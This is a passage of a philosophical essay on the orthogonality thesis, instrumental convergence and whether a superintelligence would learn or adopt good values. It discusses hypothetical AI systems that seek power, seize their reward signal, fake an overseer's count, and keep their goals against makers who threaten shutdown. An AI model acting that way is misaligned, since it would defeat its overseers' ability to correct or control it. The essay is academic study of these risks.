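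His first step concerns agents that could exist in theory and relies on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis about the world it is in. Each hypothesis includes a rule for giving out rewards, and simpler hypotheses start with exponentially higher probabilities. AIXI updates these probabilities as observations come in and always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores without a separate instruction because it expects some information to bring more reward later.

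Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent among those that maximise a reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that this is true only on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward across the environments considered, weighted by their starting probabilities, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. The starting probabilities can also be badly chosen. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a version of AIXI that starts out strongly believing that it will never get another reward if it departs from some arbitrary policy. It may follow that policy for ever, even if the policy is poor.

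These qualifications do not affect Armstrong's main point, which is that AIXI works the same way whatever the rewards are for. If someone rewards it for paperclips, it will use all its ability to get that reward. But the reward is then its final goal and the paperclips are only a means, so it might get more reward by seizing control of the reward signal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since replaced the reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and proved that an optimal policy exists. Continuous here means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference to the utility. This allows many more final goals, although paperclips still count only through what the agent does and observes.

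No computer can run AIXI exactly, so to reach an agent that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines a super-agent with unlimited resources designing the most effective real-world agent it can for some goal. This does not quite prove his point, because the best possible paperclip maximiser might still be fairly unintelligent if that goal somehow limited the intelligence of every realistic mind.

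Armstrong's next argument is better. If no efficient agent could have some goal, then even a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve it. But suppose a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless we made as many paperclips as possible. We would surely become very good at making them. Our final goal would still be survival, but the case shows that great skill can serve a pointless end, which is most of what Armstrong needs to show.

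In the second step, Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with almost any goal that humans can understand. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a digital copy of a human brain would presumably have the goals of the original. Armstrong suggests that engineers could extend this range by building a program with two parts that act like a gunman and his hostage. A hostage will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, and he remains as intelligent as before. In the program, a simple part counts paperclips and punishes the clever part when there are too few, so the program as a whole pursues paperclips. This assumes that the clever part cannot fake the count.

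The third step concerns superintelligence. Armstrong argues mainly against convergence, the view that every superintelligence humans could design would have one of a small set of goals. If convergence were true and those goals were good, a superintelligence built by a criminal gang would always turn out to be moral, even if the gang expected this and did everything possible to prevent it.

Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. This AI would ask the oracle what each plan would lead to and choose the plan that would produce the most. Together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence must be good therefore has to say that nobody could build such an oracle. A defender of convergence might accept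 this and say that a good oracle would refuse to answer. But it would be odd if a machine could predict the consequences of plans only when whoever asked had good intentions.

Armstrong admits that his argument is weaker against the more modest view that intelligent agents cannot have some large categories of goals. He also says that his results do not prove the thesis for AIs that people could build, though they make it more likely.

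### Four claims under one name

People use the orthogonality thesis to support at least four different claims.

1. A highly intelligent mind with bad or pointless final goals is logically possible.
2. Someone could build such a mind, and it could keep those goals in at least some environments.
3. Building it would be no harder than building an equally intelligent benevolent mind.
4. The AIs that people actually build are likely to have bad goals.

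The factory machine and AIXI are strong evidence for logical possibility, since they describe planning methods that work with many different values.

The claim that someone could build such a mind needs more support, and Armstrong's second and third steps provide some. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain how an AI's environment could give it a reason to change its goals. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips promises to reward Alice if she helps it. She refuses to help because she expects it to break its promise, since rewarding her afterward would waste resources. If she can inspect its goals, the AI may get more paperclips by rewriting itself to care about keeping its word. A more intelligent AI might make different changes, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence.

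Miller and colleagues conclude that more or less any goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence in some environments, but not all. The pressure on an AI to change its goals disappears if it is by far the most powerful agent around, which is also when its goals matter most to everyone else.

Heylighen (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He thinks that intelligence and values cannot be separated in real systems. No machine can work through every possible consequence of every action, so it needs some way of ignoring what is irrelevant, a difficulty that AI researchers call the frame problem. Heylighen argues that animals solve it with many different evolved values, such as a dislike of bitter food, and that language models solve it by absorbing the values implicit in human writing. He thinks a machine with a single overriding goal would be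 unable to narrow down the endless possibilities.

Heylighen may well be right that efficient thinking requires a sense of what matters, but that sense does not have to come with goodwill. A successful fraudster, for example, knows what his victims care about. Yudkowsky imagines that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still remember to eat. Our sense of relevance, whatever its origin, would serve that goal well. Heylighen's argument therefore gives some reason to expect that language models will pick up human values, though whether they do is an empirical question. It does not show that nobody could build an intelligent machine with bad values.

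It is less clear whether bad goals would be as easy to build into an AI as good ones. Yudkowsky defends what he calls the strong form of the thesis, that an agent with a given goal faces no difficulties beyond those of the goal itself. An AI that wanted the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd would fail, but so would any other agent with that goal. The strong form doesn't cover how hard it is to give a machine the goal in the first place. Bostrom thinks that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values. Heylighen's account suggests the opposite for language models, because they learn from human writing and someone would have to force a narrow goal like making paperclips on them. The answer depends on how engineers build AI, so AIXI and Parfit's Tuesday example can't settle it.

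None of these arguments shows that bad goals are likely. Critics complain that writers on AI risk defend the claim that a malevolent superintelligence is possible, then treat it as probable. The thesis's name adds to the confusion, since "orthogonal" can also suggest that two things are uncorrelated. A related mistake is to infer that a superintelligence will probably have a terrible goal because most possible goals would be terrible for people. AI developers don't choose goals at random, just as cooks don't choose ingredients at random. Most dinners are fine, even though most possible mixtures of chemicals would make a terrible dinner. Armstrong says that particular teams with particular aims will build the first AIs, and that the thesis is mainly a warning to them that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

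This limits how far the thesis counts against the argument for handover. If "greater intelligence brings better values" means that intelligence guarantees good values, then a single possible counterexample refutes it. But it might only describe a tendency, which a possible counterexample wouldn't refute. Tall people tend to be heavier than short people, even though a tall person can weigh less than a short one. To find out whether intelligent minds tend to have better values, we have to look at how actual minds develop.

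### What the case for danger needs

Tarsney sets out a common argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Power, including money, resources and staying in existence, is useful for a wide range of final goals, so intelligent agents will tend to seek it. Bostrom calls this general pattern instrumental convergence. Nobody can be very confident before releasing a new AI that training has removed this tendency, and a superhuman AI that sought power could do enormous harm.

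Orthogonality supports only the middle part of this argument, which requires only that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bad goals need not be as easy to build in as good ones, or more likely than not, because even a modest chance of catastrophe is worth worrying about. The argument also requires the separate claim that it is hard to align an AI, or at least to know that one has succeeded. Tarsney is unsure whether this claim will turn out to be true.

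Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, grants the orthogonality thesis for the sake of argument and disputes the claim about power, focusing on physical resources. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, so the argument depends on what "promotes" means. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Sharadin asks what baseline the action should be compared with. The baseline can't be doing nothing, because then doing nothing could never promote a goal, and sometimes it does, as when a job applicant will get the post as long as he doesn't pester the department.

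His solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Acquiring enormous resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an AI has to choose between those two extremes. We could avoid that by making sure it always had access to a moderate amount. Acquiring enormous rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but it does not promote every goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin argues that the argument also fails on the main rival account, on which actions promote a goal by making the world fit it more closely.

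One could reply that more resources nearly always help a little. For example, a millionaire could have gum flown in if the shop were shut. But such a small reason to acquire resources might rarely outweigh the reasons against doing so, and Sharadin thinks any dangerous reasons of this kind are probably very weak.

His objection works less well for goals that have no natural limit. A paperclip maximiser can always make more paperclips with more steel, so it has reason to prefer enormous resources to moderate ones. Tarsney's own results also support a limited version of the claim about power. He finds that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly all power. How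 dangerous a superintelligence would be therefore depends partly on whether its final goals are more like maximising paperclips or buying gum, and the orthogonality thesis allows both.

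## Would a machine that knew what is right be moved to do it?

A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might work out that killing people to make them is wrong, and this knowledge might change what it wanted and did. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who defends the orthogonality thesis, considered this objection in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and again in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). The objection has three premises.

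1. Realism: some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks.
2. Knowability: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which moral claims are true.
3. Internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them will act on them.

If all three are true, a superintelligence will act morally. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical, and remarks how fortunate it would be if the laws of nature guaranteed that every sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would strive for the good. But he admits that if the Tall Order is true, most of his defence of orthogonality fails.

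### Why the objection needs all three premises

Häggström imagines a superintelligent AI that wants only to win at the board game Go and knows that killing all humans would improve its chances. Suppose someone tells it that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering. The AI could agree and go ahead anyway, because it doesn't care about commandments, pleasure or suffering. It might react differently if it learned that killing everyone is objectively wrong, but it can learn this only if moral realism is true.

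Moral realism is not enough to show that a superintelligence would do what is right, because some truths are out of reach. There is a fact about how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, but being cleverer would not help a historian find it. If moral truths were like that, a superintelligence could be as ignorant of them as we are. Even a machine that knew them might not care about them, just as someone can learn the rules of cricket without caring who wins. The internalist premise rules out this indifference.

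That premise is stronger than what most internalists believe, which is only that a moral judgement brings "at least a minimal motivation" (*Meta-ethics and AI*, 2026). A twinge of reluctance would be enough for that, and, as Bostrom argued, a stronger desire could outweigh it. To show that the machine would behave well, the objection must also claim that moral motivation beats every other motive in a very intelligent mind. A superintelligence might also adopt several conflicting goals and be unable to act at all, as Corabi (2017) argues in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*.

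*Against Coercion* (2026) contains a recent version of the realist hope. It argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the true values whether or not its designers want it to. If a "genuine moral agent" means one that cares about what is right, the conclusion is nearly trivial, but then we need some reason to think that a superintelligence would be such an agent.

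### How many philosophers accept the premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), reports how specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. About 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured its rival, externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no motivation to do it. Among all 1,429 philosophers who answered the survey's question on moral motivation, 41% favoured internalism and 39% externalism. The survey did not ask whether people can know moral truths, but Dung says scepticism about this plays only a minor role in current debates.

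The published shares alone are compatible with anywhere from about 7% to 41% of metaethicists accepting both realism and internalism. Multiplying 65% by 41% gives 27%, but that figure would be right only if the two views were independent.

Dung thinks moral realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists. Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate helps explain why. Someone who accepts it and also thinks moral judgements always motivate has to treat those judgements as attitudes rather than beliefs, as non-cognitivists do. She is an internalist, but her position doesn't support the objection, because it may leave no moral truths for a machine to discover.

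The survey data weakly support the same conclusion. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, reports a correlation of 0.19 between realism and externalism, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the correlation were equally strong among the metaethicists surveyed in 2020, about 22% of them would accept both views. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys of different groups. It also favours the objection, because the survey question grouped people who think moral judgements bring slight motivation with people who think they settle what an agent does.

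A minority view among experts can still be true. Going by the figures, each of the objection's premises is respectable, but probably fairly few experts accept all of them.

### The professor who does not care

In his main reply, Dung grants all the premises, including a strong form of internalism on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates whoever makes it. He argues that a superintelligence might still behave terribly.

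His test case is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but is not moved by it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and gives her friends wise advice, but feels no reluctance to be cruel herself. Psychopaths may be real amoralists. Externalists use the amoralist as evidence against internalism, because she seems to judge that cruelty is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

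Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist and disagree only about how to describe her. They say she does not sincerely judge that cruelty is wrong. On one account, which Dung traces to R. M. Hare, she uses "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what other people call wrong". On another, she has not fully mastered the word.

Internalism is therefore a claim about when we should say that someone has made a moral judgement. It does not predict what moral learning will cause anyone to do. Suppose nobody is a true fan of a football club unless he cares whether it wins. A statistician who studies the club for years may still not care, in which case he isn't a true fan.

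Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this outcome. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

A defender of the objection can reply that nobody knows something without sincerely believing it. The knowability premise is that a superintelligence would know moral truths, so if the premise is true, the machine makes sincere moral judgements, and strong internalism implies that they motivate it. This reply is valid, but it makes the premise much harder to support. The premise seemed plausible because intelligent agents are good at gathering evidence, spotting bad arguments and answering hard questions. The professor is good at all of these. If knowing about ethics also requires caring about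 it, then being good at answering ethical questions is no longer enough to show that a machine has moral knowledge.

To repair the objection, its defender would have to show that intelligence makes an agent care about what is right as well as know it. Dung describes the general task as showing that an agent cannot have, or cannot learn, certain problem-solving abilities unless it has certain final goals.

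Dung's reply also has a gap. He says that whatever stops the amoralist from making genuine moral judgements has nothing to do with her intelligence. That is easy to accept if she only lacks motivation, but less obvious if she lacks some moral concept, because failing to grasp a concept sounds like an intellectual failing, and a superintelligence should have few of those. A physicist blind from birth might use an instrument to sort red things from green ones without a mistake, yet she arguably wouldn't fully understand what red is. More intelligence would not help her, since she needs sight. If the amoralist lacks a moral concept, Dung's claim holds only if her case is like the physicist's. His opponents need her to be more like a student who would understand if she thought harder.

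### What if the machine is rational?

Many internalists hold a weaker view, conditional internalism, which allows for cases such as severe depression. On this view, a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it if she meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational.

If the condition is psychological normality, the view has little bearing on machines, since nobody expects a superintelligence to have a normal human psychology. Practical rationality is a more promising condition, because a superintelligence would surely be rational in some sense. But if being rational means only choosing effective means to one's ends, a paperclip maximiser is already fully rational, and it is hard to see why this should make it care about ethics. The objection needs a kind of rationality that rules out some ends, and a reason to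 think a superintelligence would have it.

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that a rational agent acts on principles and must be able to will that everyone act on the same ones. A man who borrows money on a false promise to repay fails this test, because if everyone in need of money did the same, nobody would believe such promises and his would not get him the loan. Kant also thought that a being whose will always followed reason would do what is right without experiencing it as a duty. Humans, in his view, feel duty as a constraint because they have desires that conflict with it. A superintelligence without human temptations might seem a good candidate for such a being.

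The lying borrower can reply that he wants to be the exception and isn't proposing that everyone lie. Kant then has to show that making an exception of himself is irrational, not merely unfair. The paperclip maximiser is an even harder case because it needs no exception for itself. It could will that every agent in the universe make paperclips, whatever the consequences.

Kant had other arguments, but they too work better on people than on machines. He argued that nobody can will a world in which people never help each other, because everyone may one day need help. A machine far more powerful than everyone else might never need any. He also argued that every rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself, for a reason that applies equally to all other rational beings. But a paperclip maximiser values itself only as a means of making paperclips, and would melt itself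 down if that produced more of them.

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to derive morality from much less, starting from the fact that an agent acts for purposes, whatever they are.

1. I act for some purpose that I regard as good.
2. I cannot achieve my purposes without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
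3. I must therefore hold that others ought not to take them from me, which is to claim a right to them.
4. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent with purposes has the same ground.
6. So I must accept that they all have the same right.

If the argument works, anyone who acts and denies that others have these rights contradicts himself. A paperclip maximiser has a purpose and needs electricity and room to act, so it too would contradict itself if it denied that others have them.

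The weak point is step 3, as Bernard Williams and others have argued. A chess player needs her queen and will try hard to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. Similarly, a machine can guard its power supply without believing that anyone has a duty not to cut it off. Gewirth answered that an agent who doesn't think others ought to leave its freedom alone must accept that they may take it away, and that this conflicts with regarding freedom as necessary. But the chess player accepts that her opponent may take her queen, in the sense that no rule forbids it, and she can consistently try to stop him.

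For the argument to work, Gewirth's defenders would have to show both that an agent's needs commit it to claims about what others ought to do and that a machine would be moved to resolve the contradiction. An efficient paperclip maximiser has reason to remove inconsistencies that reduce its output of paperclips, but an inconsistent theory of rights might not affect that output.

A minority of philosophers today take Kant's approach. In the 2020 survey, 19% of those who answered a question about practical reason favoured a Kantian view, while 31% favoured a Humean one and 39% an Aristotelian one.

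### Indifference to Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays supports a more modest claim, that at least some final preferences are irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit rules out the obvious excuses for him. During a Tuesday, the man cares about his pain as anyone would. When he books a worse operation for a future Tuesday, he knows that it will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that the days of the week are only a convention.

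If rationality requires only having consistent preferences and pursuing them effectively, it is hard to find anything wrong with this man. Yet most people feel that something is wrong with him. If they are right, some preferences are irrational in themselves, and wanting only paperclips might be one of them.

Parfit's complaint was that the man draws an arbitrary line. Abelard Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, examines this complaint with a simpler character, Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than equal pain on other days, whether the Mondays are past, present or future. The argument against Garfield is that a rational agent's preferences do not depend on differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another, and that the day of the week gives no such reason, because the pain feels the same on every day. The argument still allows a preference for chocolate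 ice cream over vanilla, because people who prefer chocolate normally enjoy it more, and enjoyment is a reason.

But Podgorski points out that a follower of Hume will reject the principle, since on Hume's view no one needs a reason for a basic preference. A Humean can still criticise someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, because those preferences conflict with one another, but Garfield's preferences don't conflict. Podgorski distinguishes structural requirements of rationality, which concern whether attitudes fit together, from substantive requirements, which concern whether good reasons support them. Garfield meets the structural requirements, so the case against him depends on there being substantive requirements on basic preferences, which Humeans deny.

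Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to the philosopher Richard Chappell's summary in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she fills in the story in two ways. In one, the man's preferences flip at midnight. His Monday self plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, as if two people were fighting over one body. In the other, his preferences never change. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that some quirk of evolution makes him feel detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals, so Indy is odd but no longer seems irrational.

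Chappell objects that Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, so he may just have the ordinary preference for feeling pain when it won't bother him. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice. A machine will give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, with no detachment and perhaps a false belief that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

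This is a good objection to the Indy example, but it is less effective against Street's broader position that someone could have perfectly coherent values and still care about very strange things. Chappell's verdict on the man who picks Tuesday is, as he says, an intuition. Street would need an example in which the Tuesday pain is just as bad and the man still seems reasonable, while Parfit's side would need an argument that persuades people who don't share the intuition.

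Even if Parfit is right, the example does little to show that a superintelligence would give up irrational goals, because the man makes no mistake of fact or logic that greater intelligence could correct. Someone who says that a superintelligence would also be rational in Parfit's richer sense is assuming the link between intelligence and good goals that she set out to prove. The example is also about a man's own pain, and it takes a further argument to get from there to concern for other people, especially for a machine that may never feel pain.

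### Can general intelligence find moral truths?

A more direct argument for linking intelligence with moral knowledge is that a machine able to take over the world would need to be good at reasoning in general. It would have to master mathematics and logic, which, like ethics, are not about physical objects. If it could discover truths in those fields, it would be strange if it could not discover ethical truths too. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser does little to weaken this argument. We can also imagine a genius who is right about everything except evolution, and some clever people are creationists, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

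This is a fair reason not to treat the orthogonality thesis as obvious. The problem with the comparison is that mistakes about evolution or arithmetic tend to lead to failed predictions or contradictory proofs, while it is unclear what would go wrong for someone with consistent but terrible moral views. If reasoning mostly makes an agent's views fit together better, then agents that start from very different values could each become consistent and never agree. A realist can answer that reasoning also gives people new insights, and that a person who once saw nothing wrong with the Tuesday man might come to see the problem by reflection. To make this convincing for machines, the realist would have to explain how even an inquirer that began with no human values could notice a moral mistake. She would also still have to deal with the amoralist, who already knows what is right but is not moved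 to do it.

Defenders of orthogonality also have an objection to answer. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He has since acknowledged that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that machines can have fixed final goals of that kind, which is the point in dispute.

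A better answer would describe how a mind could understand ethics thoroughly without changing its goals. The factory machine is a start, since one could add every true moral statement to its beliefs and leave its goals the same. A realist like Kant or Parfit will say that such a machine doesn't fully understand those statements. The defender of orthogonality then has to show either that the machine does fully understand them or that the missing understanding wouldn't affect its power.

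Even if the objection succeeded, a moral superintelligence might not be safe for people. Häggström recalls a scenario from Bostrom in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a superintelligence that knew this morality and acted on it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure and humans would keep the Milky Way. But a machine that always did what was best by this standard would have no reason to agree.

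## Would a highly intelligent machine revise its goals for the better?

Even if knowing what is right did not immediately motivate a machine to do it, the machine might reflect on its goals and replace bad ones with better ones. People sometimes do this. Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, starts out caring about money and ends up caring about his neighbours, and most readers think he has improved. If intelligence made such improvement likely, a superintelligence's initial goals would matter much less.

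### Why a machine might protect its goals

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and someone urges it to adopt a moral goal instead. It expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its present goal, but only about a hundred if it switches, because it would spend its time on famine relief. It still has its present goal when it makes this choice, so it compares the two options only by the number of paperclips and keeps that goal.

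The paperclip machine might correctly predict that switching to the moral goal would save 50,000 lives, and that it would be glad afterwards to have switched. These predictions would be decisive for a machine that already had the moral goal, but this one gives them weight only if they affect the number of paperclips.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, concluded that almost any intelligent agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals. Other instrumental reasons can outweigh this one. Suppose the machine's makers threaten to switch it off before it makes a single paperclip unless it adopts the moral goal, and it thinks they will carry out the threat with probability *p*. If it refuses, it expects (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 paperclips, which is less than the hundred it expects if it accepts only when *p* is above 99.99%. If the makers offered a mixed goal that still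 allowed 400,000 paperclips, the machine would do better to accept if *p* were above 60%. Its decision depends on the threat and the offer, not on the moral merit of the new goal.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think a superintelligence could question its goals more deeply than this. They examine an argument that AI could destroy humanity, which has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that this covers nearly everything humans can think about, including ethics. The second premise, in their view, is true only of instrumental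 intelligence. If they are right, the two premises can't be combined to show that AI could destroy humanity.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who fear AI suppose that such a program could realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. A program that could think only about the board would not threaten anyone. If it can think beyond the board, they argue, it is arbitrary to assume that it can't question the goal of winning.

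They illustrate this with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The general seems to have a broader kind of intelligence, but the goal she reconsiders is instrumental, and she reconsiders it because she still wants to win the war. She would be a better example if she asked whether her side deserved to win. Some people do ask this, and a few change sides.

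Häggström replied in 2021 that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Everything the Go program works out about power supplies and bribes helps it win, and he finds it hard to name any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since humans can, but leaves open how often it would. He thinks it would judge those goals by the ones it already had, and would therefore rarely change them.

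He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to accept it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. It could also consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility". If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, and the killing would not affect the number of wins, the machine will reject the claim as false. This reply works only if "utility" refers to the machine's own goal and not to some objective standard.

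Häggström suggested in his answer to Lindenfors that a machine that gave up paperclips for ecosystems must have had a goal like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up" all along. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular. But such a goal is possible, so someone could build a machine to look for worthier goals. Whether its goals improved would depend on the standard of worthiness its builders gave it.

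Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence could ask whether its goals are good, but this doesn't settle how it would answer or whether it would act on the answer. They also don't claim that the answer would suit people, and they think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it.

### When changing a goal pays

Häggström describes a case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its own goal. A more powerful AI captures it, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal.

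Miller and colleagues, who gave the example of a machine that rewrote its goal so that Alice could trust its promise, list three conditions that most such cases meet. The machine expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals. The machine still judges the change by its present goal, as in the argument for goal preservation, but it reaches a different conclusion because other agents react to its goals.

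Keeping promises is a moral improvement, but many other goal changes that would benefit a machine are not. Suppose two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly hates to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, so a machine could gain by becoming greedier. It could also gain by becoming a more convincing blackmailer.

Even honesty can be a disadvantage, so a machine may prefer to remain able to lie. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which it is will raid only the surrounding fields. But if everyone knows that the machine cannot lie, it will say so whenever the castle is strong. If it stays silent, the attacker can infer that the castle is weak and will destroy it.

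A series of changes can also leave a machine with goals it would originally have opposed. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both come to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally so that they can trust each other. They then meet a powerful AI that values thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks that peace would bring outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Each change made sense given the machine's goals at the time, but the former paperclip maximiser now wants to eliminate all paperclips.

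Miller and colleagues suggest changing goals only in a way that also rules out later changes that would be bad by the standard of the original goal. A benevolent machine would need the same precaution, because a similar series of bargains could lead it away from good values.

### Goals that a machine has to learn

The goal of maximising paperclips doesn't specify what counts as a paperclip. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or ordinary clips in a world where the machine has left no paper and nobody to use them. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance. Petersen concludes that a machine with any complex goal would have to learn what its goal is, and he thinks ethics could enter through this learning.

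He first has to deal with what he calls Hume's dilemma. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its final goal by a deeper standard, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing.

Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, which is roughly how well the machine's beliefs and aims fit together. Coherence is too formal to be a goal, but it can rule some goals out. For example, a machine can't coherently want both to make and not to make clips under 20 nanometres, or keep trying to make clips from a material it has discovered doesn't exist. People deliberate like this too. Someone who wants to be happy still has to work out what happiness would be for her, and in doing so she partly settles what she wants.

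Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. A machine with long-term plans relies on later versions of itself to continue them. Because software can copy and alter itself, no sharp line divides its future self from a separate descendant with the same goal. The machine should therefore see itself as one link in a chain of agents that pass on their aims, which runs back to its human designers and the people who influenced them. To find out what its own goal is, it would consider what those people wanted, presumably useful paperclips. Since people's aims conflict, it would have to find a coherent way to take them all into account, and Petersen thinks that doing so plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

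He estimates a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. The estimate is low because several plausible claims all have to be true. For example, five independent claims that are each 80% likely have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true. He makes an exception for very simple goals, which a machine might not need to learn, such as making clips of an exactly specified alloy, shape and size.

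The weakest step in Petersen's argument is from future agents to past ones. A machine has a reason to care what its successors want, because its plans depend on them. Its designers' wishes are evidence of what they meant, but the machine can know this without caring about it. A woman can understand exactly why her parents hoped she would become a doctor and still become a sculptor without being incoherent. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

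Uncertainty about its goal does not make a machine safe either. Petersen discusses a proposal in which a machine scores each plan by every goal it might have and weights each score by the probability that the goal is the right one. Suppose the machine is 90% sure that only usable clips count. A plan to make a million usable clips scores a million. A plan to make a billion tiny, useless clips scores 0.1 × 1 billion, or 100 million, so the machine prefers the useless clips.

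Engineers could build a machine that defers to human intentions, and its goals would then improve as it learned to understand those intentions. This improvement would depend on the deference the engineers built in, so an equally intelligent machine that deferred to no one would not improve in the same way.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The usual case for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. But they argue that when an agent gives up a goal, it never fails to take the required means to a goal it has.

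Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. She is not irrational on Tuesday, because she no longer has the goal, and she did not turn down any cake on Monday while she still had the goal.

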